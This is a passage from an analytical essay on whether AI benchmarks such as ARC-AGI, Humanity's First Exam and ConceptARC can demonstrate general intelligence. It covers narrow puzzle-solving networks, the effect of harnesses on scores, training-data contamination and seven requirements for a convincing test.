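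In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether language models that improve at mathematics also improve at other kinds of task. They examined more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that succeeded at mathematics had not carried their gains over. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. The model often got worse at other tasks when it learned by imitating worked solutions, but improved at them when it learned by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers.

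Whether training on one task helps with others depends on the subject as well as the method. In another 2025 study, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained models by trial and error on six kinds of problem. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they practised on a different subject. They needed practice on the same kind of problem to improve much at logic puzzles, simulations or questions about tables. The first three subjects are common in the text that models initially learn from, so the later training may have helped them use what they already knew rather than given them a new general ability.

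These experiments used much weaker models than today's, and transfer may have improved since. But they show that training on mathematics can make a model better at other things, as we would expect in Epoch's deep world, or can improve only its mathematics score. We can't tell from that score which has happened.

### Predicting one unusual system

All the correlations in these studies come from samples made up almost entirely of language models whose developers wanted them to do many things. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has scored between 10% and 90% on at least four benchmarks, and Zhu required results on at least eight. A chess program couldn't meet either requirement, because it can't take the other tests. These requirements are sensible for comparing language models, but because of them, the correlations can't show whether a system that passes one test might be unable to do anything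 else.

If we know only that a system is a typical new language model, its score on one hard benchmark is good evidence of how it will do on others. The usual correlation is no longer a good guide once we learn that its developers spent six months preparing it for that benchmark. Similarly, a man's weight is normally evidence about his health, but much weaker evidence if he is a sumo wrestler. The more unusual a system is, the more we have to rely on evidence about that system itself.

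Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, suggest a way to collect such evidence, which they compare to judging a high jumper. We can't predict whether an athlete will clear her next jump just from knowing that she has cleared 85% of them, because we don't know how high the bars were. But if we know that she can reliably clear two metres and no more, we can predict that she will fail at three.

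Researchers rated test questions on how much each one demands of 18 abilities, such as working memory and understanding other people's beliefs, and estimated the level of demand at which each of six AI systems begins to fail. The results varied more between abilities than between model families. A single overall score would have hidden most of this variation.

To predict how well a system will do a job, we would also need to know what the job demands. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work, but not how much of each the work required. They can therefore say which systems look most promising for a job, but not whether any system could do it. They recommend trying a system out before relying on it, just as employers give new staff a probationary period.

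## Can a narrow program pass a test built to require general intelligence?

We can use ARC-AGI to see how well a program much narrower than a language model can do on such a test. Chollet designed it so that narrow programs would fail, and thousands of people have spent six years building programs to beat it.

We can't compare all the programs' scores directly, because the puzzles and the conditions differ. Anyone can study the public puzzles before building a program. ARC Prize keeps a semi-private set for testing companies' models over the internet, and a fully private set for its contest. Contest entries also have to run on limited hardware. Chollet and colleagues explain that in 2025 each entry had 12 hours and four graphics chips to solve 240 unseen puzzles. Entries had no internet access, so they couldn't send the puzzles to a large commercial model.

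### From blind search to o3

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winning program solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by brute-force search. A program of this kind tries combinations of small hand-written operations, such as rotating or cropping a grid, until one combination turns the first grid of every example into the second. With 100 operations there are 100 one-step combinations, 10,000 two-step combinations and a million three-step combinations, so the search soon becomes impractical as the rules get longer. The program also works only on coloured grids.

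This remained the dominant method for three years. Then people began to use language models to propose the programs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an entry from June 2024 in which Ryan Greenblatt had a model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. The entry scored 43% on the semi-private set.

The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest (ARC Prize, 2024). The breakthrough was *test-time training*. A network normally stops learning before anyone uses it, but with this method it keeps learning from the few solved examples in each new puzzle, usually from many rotated and recoloured copies of them, before it answers.

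In December 2024 Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, at about $20 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%, which would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle at the same price per unit of computation. He estimated that paying a person would cost about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had included public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in o3's training, but o3 was a general model that could also write software and solve mathematics problems.

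### Tiny networks that know only puzzles

In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau showed that a program with little knowledge can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. Her Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters, while many language models have hundreds of billions. ARC Prize lists the model's scores as about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and gave the work first prize for papers in its 2025 contest.

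The network stores a draft answer and a separate set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle. In training, it gets a correction after each revision instead of only at the end, so it learns to improve a wrong answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it from scratch on puzzles and altered copies of them. Its training data contained no text, and it can only output grids. The same design can learn Sudoku or mazes, but each task requires training a new network.

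In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes another small network, trained in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It learns a separate label for every puzzle, including the test puzzles, and trains on their examples without seeing the answers. It would have no label for a new puzzle until somebody trained it again. CompressARC, which also won a prize in 2025, is narrower still, because it trains only on the puzzle it is solving.

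| Program | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | about 45% | about 8% |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | about 20–34% | about 4% |

All three scored far lower on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, as we would expect if its designers had removed most of the puzzles that a narrow program could solve. But general models also had single-digit scores on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out, so the drop may mean only that the puzzles were harder for narrow and general programs alike.

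A program can solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger describe one such program, AlexNot, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot searches for short programs that account for a puzzle's examples. It keeps the better candidates, alters them and tries again, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles for a fraction of a cent per puzzle. A separate version rediscovered equations in physics and biology from noisy measurements, so the method can be used beyond grids, although the program that solves the puzzles works only on grids.

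### The contest results of December 2026

NVIDIA researchers won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with a score of 24.03%. They trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters on artificial puzzles and then used test-time training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the cost as $0.20 a puzzle.

A year later the scores were far higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that ARC Prize released on December 4. Four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The company Tufa Labs came second and also won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

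A contest entry can contain a general model, even though ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes contest entries as "purpose-built", which makes them sound as narrow as chess programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains how one entry that does contain a general model works. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards, which rank entries while the contest is running.

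Frieder started with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters. For each puzzle, several copies of the model work separately, each writing and testing a program for the rule. A further step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In a game, the model makes a few moves to test an idea about the rules, then records in files what it has confirmed and ruled out. It learns about each new game only through these files and the recent conversation, because its parameters don't change in response to the game.

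Much of the work went into making the model fit on the contest's chips. Storing its 176 billion numbers at the usual 16 bits each would take 352 gigabytes, far more than the chips can hold. Frieder removed parts of the network, stored much of the rest at three bits per number, and for some submissions trained the model further by trial and error. The original model could discuss almost any subject, but compression and extra training can damage abilities that the puzzles don't use. We would have to test the contest version on other tasks to know how general it still is.

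Tufa Labs has tried both a narrow program and a general one. In August 2025 it won a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 with a small image-processing network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. The program found solutions by guided trial and error and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. By June 2026 the company's entry used a general language model with 27 billion parameters, which played by writing and running its own Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools made the model play worse, and attributed its gains to better models and to letting the model see the board as an image.

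That was a mid-contest version, and the December winner may differ. Faisal's article doesn't explain how Chen's program works or whether it can do anything besides the puzzles, so the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't show whether a narrow program has passed.

Faisal mentions a network that is almost certainly narrow. It has 76 million parameters, was trained from scratch, and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It is about eleven times the size of the Tiny Recursive Model and scored more than four times as high. Its score is also higher than the one that won the 2025 contest.

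### General models on the games

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two later models playing the games, on which they scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a button did without working out how that could help them win. They also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris and Frogger, and wasted moves following rules that didn't apply.

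In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The first level could be completed despite this mistake, but the second required the real rule, and the model never recovered. Anyone who looked only at the first level would have concluded that the model understood the game.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score puzzled OpenAI, which points out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI thought the harness partly caused the low score.

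### What each harness supplied

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains OpenAI's two complaints about it. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only 42 screens fit within that limit.

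A person who is very good at working out rules might still play an unfamiliar board game badly if they forgot, after each turn, why they had made their move, and if somebody kept tearing the early pages out of their notebook.

OpenAI's replacement kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

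GPT-6 Astra had two scores on the semi-private games in September, from a similar pair of harnesses. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter, which preserved its reasoning and condensed long conversations. The adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

ARC Prize's results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest why. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. Astra may have spent much of the extra reasoning under the standard harness rediscovering what it had worked out several moves earlier.

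Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". At that setting there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so a fuller record of the game must have helped too.

Constantin is right that people shouldn't compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models had different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. But the article's title goes too far. Sol got much the same help from OpenAI's harness and reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games, so Astra itself must have contributed a great deal.

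Other harnesses supply much more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes one called Schema, which gives the model a method for playing. The model has to identify the objects on the screen, write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. That figure is slightly inflated, because when Sol scored below 80% on a game, the researchers reran the game at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

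| Model | Games | What the harness supplied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Recent moves and short notes | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Earlier reasoning and a summary of old messages | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | A method for writing and testing the rules | 95.35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Recent moves and short notes | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Notes that the model chose to keep | 62.7% |
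| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Earlier reasoning and a summary of old messages | 99.9% |

A harness can also give a model what another model has learned, much as a walkthrough helps a human player. The software company Agno reports that a small Google model scored 37.33 on public games by itself and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6.

In the extreme case, the harness supplies the answers. ARC Prize published a program that replays recorded human moves, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives its score on the public games as 100%. The program is a real but much smaller counterpart to Block's hypothetical machine with stored replies. Because replaying moves can earn a perfect score, nobody should infer anything about intelligence from a score on the public games alone.

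The Duke University harness is a less obvious case. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. It let the model run Python code to search and analyse the record of its past moves. The researchers developed it on three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the rest. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses of this kind don't carry over to unfamiliar games, and that the model could perceive the screens well. The failure on the second game supports the first conclusion. The evidence that the model could perceive the screens is weaker, because Opus could have used the code to read screens that it would have misread by itself.

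General-purpose tools didn't help much by themselves. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an existing program for running AI agents, and gave it memory and the ability to run code. The adapted program scored 5.2% on the public games.

The newest models' scores still differ between harnesses. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, but I think the adapter scores are more informative about whether a model can learn the games, because this kind of adapter contains no information about how to win.

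### Whether the tests required generality

One explanation of this record is that the tests never required general intelligence, so a good enough specialist could pass any of them. Another is that the general models gained a real ability to learn unfamiliar rules, which specialists can imitate only on some of the puzzles.

The tiny networks are strong evidence that a system can get a middling score on ARC-AGI-1 without being general. A network trained on no text can solve nearly half the puzzles, so a score of 45% is almost no evidence of whether a system is general. o3's 87.5% could still be more informative, because the puzzles that the tiny networks miss may require something those networks lack.

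The evidence from ARC-AGI-2 is more evenly balanced. The best-understood contest entries did well by using a large general model, which suggests that general knowledge or skill helped. But the best score by a small network trained from scratch rose from about 8% to over 35% in a year, and it may keep rising. Chen's 91.25% could support either explanation, depending on how the program works.

General models may also have passed ARC-AGI-2 partly through specialised training. The published puzzles represent colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize didn't name the test or explain this code when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, but the model's reasoning still used the right colours. ARC Prize took this as a sign that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions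 and train on the results. The model would then need to work out very little during the test, although it could still do many other things.

The ARC-AGI-3 results support the view that the general models gained a real ability. Astra did far better than Sol with the same standard harness, on games that neither OpenAI nor the public had seen. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Two months earlier, Zeng and colleagues had needed a special harness to make models do something similar. Techniques can move from the harness into the model. For example, researchers first got language models to reason step by step by changing the prompt, and companies later trained models to do it without being asked.

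OpenAI may still have trained Astra on thousands of similar games, deliberately or not, which would explain the rapid improvement without any gain in ability outside such games. However, the contest provides some independent evidence. Frieder's model learned about the test games only by playing them and taking notes, and Tufa Labs did better with a general model than with tools it had designed for the task. If the games required only specialized tricks, we might have expected those tools to help.

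The sceptical explanation would be much stronger if a network trained only on games, with no language model, came close to Astra's score on the unpublished set. Tufa Labs' image-processing network was a program of this kind, and it won the preview contest with a score of 12.58%.

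## What a convincing test would have to do

Before anyone saw the results, a convincing test would settle as many doubts as possible about what a pass means. It would have to meet seven requirements, each guarding against a mistake that researchers have made or caught.

### State the claim before the test

Anyone who wants to claim that a model can "reason" should first say what would count as reasoning and how a test score would show it. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps, adapted from educational testing. Researchers state the conclusion they hope to draw, list the conditions under which the score would support it, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

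In 2017, sociologists invited researchers to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, including their school grades, from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.23 on the easiest outcome to predict. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, they found that the survey had missed important facts. For example, one girl with surprisingly good grades had strong support from people outside her immediate family. The low scores therefore show that these outcomes are hard to predict from this kind of survey, but not that nobody can predict them. Similarly, language models' scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 did not show that they could never learn the games.

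Claims based on success should also be narrower. Bean and colleagues found that 61% of the benchmarks they reviewed were designed to measure a combination of abilities, and they recommend measuring each ability separately. The word problems in GSM8K, for example, require reading, reasoning and arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in any of the three. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to make claims about logical reasoning.

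Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that an average score treats every question as equally informative. Two models that each get half the questions right receive the same average, even if one succeeds mainly on questions that weak models can often guess. The statistical methods behind many modern exams would rate that model lower. Testers should choose between averaging and these methods before they know which model each one favours.

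### Use tasks that nobody could prepare for

When researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse, probably because they had trained on some of the originals. Bean and colleagues add that this can happen even when developers act in good faith. Developers also keep whatever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, so their models can become specially suited to its questions without having seen them.

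A lower score on new questions doesn't prove that a model had been prepared for the old ones, because the new ones may be harder. When Recht's team rebuilt ImageNet, accuracy fell less for the more accurate recent models than for the older ones. The team would have expected the opposite if years of tuning to the old pictures had caused the drop, so they blamed small differences in how they had collected the new pictures. Testers can check whether new questions are harder by giving both sets to people who have seen neither.

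Preparation can also make a model worse at answering a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise.

Developers can prepare a model with thousands of questions of a familiar kind, so a better test would use kinds of task that people invent after the model is finished.

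### Test one system and leave it alone

Jolicoeur-Martineau's design needs a separately trained network for each kind of puzzle, so combining the networks' results would describe a system that doesn't exist.

To avoid this, testers should set the model's tools, memory, instructions and reasoning effort before the first task and keep them the same for every task. Each can change the score a lot. On the strictest score in Humanity's First Exam, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got 8% with minimum reasoning effort and 45% with high. It would be fair to use the high setting throughout, but not to try both on every task and report the better result.

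A system may still contain specialised parts. If a model opens a chess program without being told to when someone asks about chess, choosing that program is part of what the model can do. But if a tester opens the program, the tester has made that choice for the model.

### Rule out cheaper explanations

Mitchell thinks people who test AI should learn from psychologists who study infants and animals, because neither group can simply ask its subjects how they solved a problem. She offers six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other things, and should doubt every explanation, including their own. They should vary the test items, try to find out how the subject gets its answers, and consider whether it has abilities that the test doesn't reveal. They should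 also study its failures and publish disappointing results.

Pfungst's work with Clever Hans is one of her examples of productive doubt. Another began in 2007, when researchers showed infants a puppet play in which a wooden circle with eyes tried to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up, and a square pushed it back down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful characters. They had already checked some simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement.

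In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, but never after the square had pushed it down. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants preferred the square instead. When the circle bounced in both scenes, the infants chose each character about half the time. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new puppet show might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. Then in 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference. The researchers in 2007 had been careful, but they could only control for explanations they had thought of. People who design AI tests should therefore invite their critics to suggest shortcuts and run their own versions.

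To look for shortcuts, Mitchell's group asked o3 and other models to state the rule behind each answer. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple grid puzzles about ideas such as inside and outside. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle whose answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received the colours as numbers, and the stated rule from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was to find the numbers that appeared least often and choose the second smallest. This happened to produce the right answer, but it would fail on most other rows.

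When o3 received the grids as text, it completed 76% of them correctly, slightly more than the 73% people managed with pictures. However, its correct grids came with a wrong or unintended rule more often than people's did. The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of the people's rules. In over 90% of the cases they checked, the grid matched the rule o3 had stated, which makes it more likely that o3 had used that rule.

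A more direct check is whether the rule works on other grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles and gave models ten test grids for each one. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. This is less damning than it sounds, because a model that got 63% of grids right with its errors spread at random would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The best models must have found dependable rules for some puzzles and poor ones for others.

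Mondorf and colleagues also trained the Tiny Recursive Model on puzzles from their generator, and it got only 7% of the test grids right. Training a narrow program like this is a good way to find out how well a method that uses little compute can do.

The models' internal representations of the puzzles clustered by what happens to the objects, such as moving or recolouring them, even when the rules were quite different. The clusters mostly didn't follow the designers' concepts, such as inside and outside. The models may therefore have learned useful general concepts that differ from ours. A test of general intelligence shouldn't penalise an unusual rule that keeps working on new grids.

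### Keep the format from hiding the ability

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the ability a test is meant to measure, from *performance*, what someone does on the test. Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers have argued that these babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements needed to get the toy.

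Beger and colleagues found something similar when they gave models the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures. Using programming tools, o3 produced the right grid for 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the right grid for 6% and stated the rule for 24%. One reason for the wrong grids was that the models often misjudged the grid's size. The grid scores therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning when the puzzles came as text and understated it when they came as pictures.

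Bean and colleagues report that 21% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can be hard for a model to produce. They suggest testing that skill separately and letting the model try again when only the format is wrong.

Anyone who blames the format for a model's failure needs evidence, such as the rules that o3 stated or the improvement that OpenAI got on ARC-AGI-3 by letting its model keep its earlier reasoning. If a model does no better in any other format and shows no other sign of the ability being tested, it probably lacks that ability.

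### Require consistency

A model may answer a single question correctly by luck or by depending on a detail of the question. Kelly and colleagues therefore arranged Humanity's First Exam in 136 groups of four closely related questions. In one group, the model has to list the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

The strictest score is the chance that a model gets everything right when we draw four of its six answers to each question, 16 answers in all. If it answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that all four answers drawn are correct is

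$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

For a question with five correct answers, that is 5/15, or one in three. A group's score is the product of the results for its four questions. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers therefore scores 33% for that group, although 96% of its answers are correct.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 86% on the strict score. Differences between models were also larger on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers (91% versus 98%) and 29 points behind on the strict score (63% versus 92%).

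If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, we would expect a strict score of about 70%, since 0.978¹⁶ is about 0.70. It scored much higher because it got nearly all the questions right every time and a few wrong every time. Repeating one of the easy questions would never have revealed its weaknesses, but asking related questions did. This fits Jo and Wilson's warning that the usual theories of human testing treat mistakes as random, whereas a model's mistakes often depend on details such as the wording. We can remove random errors by averaging many answers to the same question, but we have to change the question to find errors that depend on its details.

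The exam doesn't show that the best models are less consistent than people. Four people answered the first question in each group once and got 91% of these questions right, but they didn't have to give 16 correct answers in a row. The designers had also removed any group if fewer than three of the four people solved its first question, and kept only questions that at least one of several older models had got wrong.

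It does show that people and models find different things hard. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. The models were much worse at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, and 73% of the models' wrong answers were mistakes about what a picture showed. A fair test would require a machine to be as consistent as people are under the same conditions, since hardly anyone could perform perfectly.

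### Show that the score predicts something else

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites research in which high scores on medical exam benchmarks did not predict how well models handled real clinical records. A hospital that chose a model by its exam score could have made a serious mistake.

Researchers can look for two patterns before they trust a score. Kearns explains that scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and should do so more strongly than either correlates with scores on a history quiz. If all the benchmarks predict one another equally well, we have no reason to think the mathematics benchmarks measure mathematics in particular.

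*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends extending this idea to a network of predictions. A theory of planning might predict that a model with a high planning score will be good at scheduling and finding routes, but not necessarily at spelling. If the results don't fit, either the theory is wrong or the test doesn't measure planning.

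Testing a claim about general intelligence requires predictions about very different activities. Earlier results show that a model's average on many benchmarks predicts its rank on another benchmark quite well, but not whether it can do an office job acceptably. So the predictions should cover how well the model will do, as well as which other models it will beat.

### Making coffee, holding a job and passing several tests

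Some people would test real activities directly instead of using puzzles to predict how well a machine would do them. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later proposal is that a machine has AGI when it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to Scientific American, people often attribute this proposal to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

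The coffee test takes place in a realistic and unfamiliar setting. The machine has to find the coffee, work out how an unfamiliar appliance operates, and avoid breaking anything. But a company could train a robot in 10,000 kitchens until it could make coffee in almost any other. To find out whether the robot was general, we would need to give it a quite different task, such as mending a shirt. The test also can't measure the abilities of a system without a body, and one pot of coffee is little evidence that a robot would succeed consistently.

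In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an *employment test*, which would measure progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test measures useful work directly, and holding a job for a year requires consistency. Nilsson wanted general systems that could learn many jobs, but a thousand specialised machines could also do a thousand jobs, so the test supports a claim about general intelligence only if one system does many of them. It would also be hard to know how much unreported help the machine had received from colleagues.

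A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus is when someone will announce a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and write working programs. To address the problem of specialised machines, the question explicitly requires one system to do all four tasks and be integrated enough to explain its answers or report on its progress with the car. It also sets the passing scores in advance. Its weakness is that developers know the four tasks and can prepare for them, and success at all four may not predict success at a fifth.

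### How four tests compare

The table shows how the seven requirements apply to a claim of general intelligence. The broad battery is the one Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, which covers ten human abilities.

| Requirement | Chess | Five-minute Turing test | ARC-AGI-3 | Broad battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear claim | No: nobody has shown that chess needs general ability | Partly: Turing said what a pass would mean, but judges often test small talk | Yes, but the makers say a pass is not proof of AGI | Yes: a full score counts as AGI |
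| Unfamiliar tasks | No: new positions, same game | Partly: judges choose the questions, but developers know the format | Mostly: new games in a known format | Only if testers keep writing new questions |
| One fixed system | Yes | Yes, if its instructions count as part of it | Yes, within each harness | Yes, if testers insist on it |
| Cheaper explanations ruled out | No: fast search is enough | No: slang and a good persona help | Partly: random play fails, but practice on similar games may help | Partly: ten specialised programs might pass |
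| Format doesn't hide ability | No: other abilities have no way to appear | No: an intelligent machine may not seem human | Partly: results depend on memory and perception | Partly: the memory tests forbid notes |
| Consistency | Yes, over many games | Partly: many judges, but short chats | Partly: later levels reuse earlier lessons | Only if testers repeat and vary the questions |
| Predicts other results | No | Not shown | Not shown for very different tasks | Partly: averages of many tests predict others |

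Chess does well on two requirements but is still a poor test of general intelligence, because a good result on one requirement can't make up for a bad result on another. The broad battery doesn't fail any requirement outright, but its ratings on several depend on how carefully people run it.

### Where the requirements conflict

Keeping a test's questions secret stops developers from preparing for them, but also stops outsiders from checking them. *Schema* (2026) notes that the unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3 are closed to general academic use. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. Their own checks led them to discard 115 of 251 groups of questions for problems such as ambiguity or incorrect answers. Outside researchers can't look for similar problems in secret questions. Testers could let a few independent reviewers inspect the questions in confidence,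 then publish them all once they have finished using them.

With a limited number of questions, testing more kinds of task gives a better idea of a model's range but a less precise score for each kind. Suppose testers have 1,000 questions and the model gets about half of them right. With ten kinds of task, they could ask 100 questions about each, and the typical error in each score would be 5 points. With 100 kinds, they could ask only ten questions about each, and the typical error would be about 16 points. Humanity's First Exam has only 18 groups of questions on reasoning and language, so GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score of 89% in that area has a 95% range from 72% to 100%.

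Realistic activities are also harder to control. If a model fails at a job, it may have misunderstood a colleague, forgotten an instruction or lacked the necessary knowledge. A puzzle can separate these causes but is less like the job. Researchers could use realistic activities to find out whether a model can do the job and, if it fails, use controlled tests to find out why.

### What would change people's minds

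Someone who thinks one well-chosen task can be enough should give up on a particular task if a narrow system passes it. For example, they might give up on proving the Riemann hypothesis as a test if a system that can only read and write Lean proved an equally hard theorem. People who think no single task is enough should become less doubtful of a test if years of well-funded attempts fail to produce a narrow system that passes it, and every system that does pass has a wide range of other abilities.

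Marcus wrote that the key question about GPT-6 Astra was how robust its models of unfamiliar environments were, and he expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. If testers gave Astra 40 such tasks without warning and it handled them as reliably as competent people do, he would have much less reason to doubt it.

Chollet said after Astra's results that progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Someone who shares his view should trust ARC-AGI-3 less if models that learn its games quickly turn out to be slow at learning unfamiliar software or a new language. They should think a model is much closer to AGI if nobody can still invent tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, which is Chollet's own criterion.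 Kelly and colleagues could still write such questions in the summer of 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released later, got 98% of them right.

People who care only about breadth should be worried by a model that passes a large battery of tests but fails at ordinary activities outside it. If a model got full marks for all ten abilities Hendrycks and colleagues list but couldn't run a small shop for a month, these people would have to admit that the list was incomplete. If the model could also run the shop, plan a wedding and teach a beginners' class without special preparation, a sceptic would need to name something else a generally intelligent system should be able to do.
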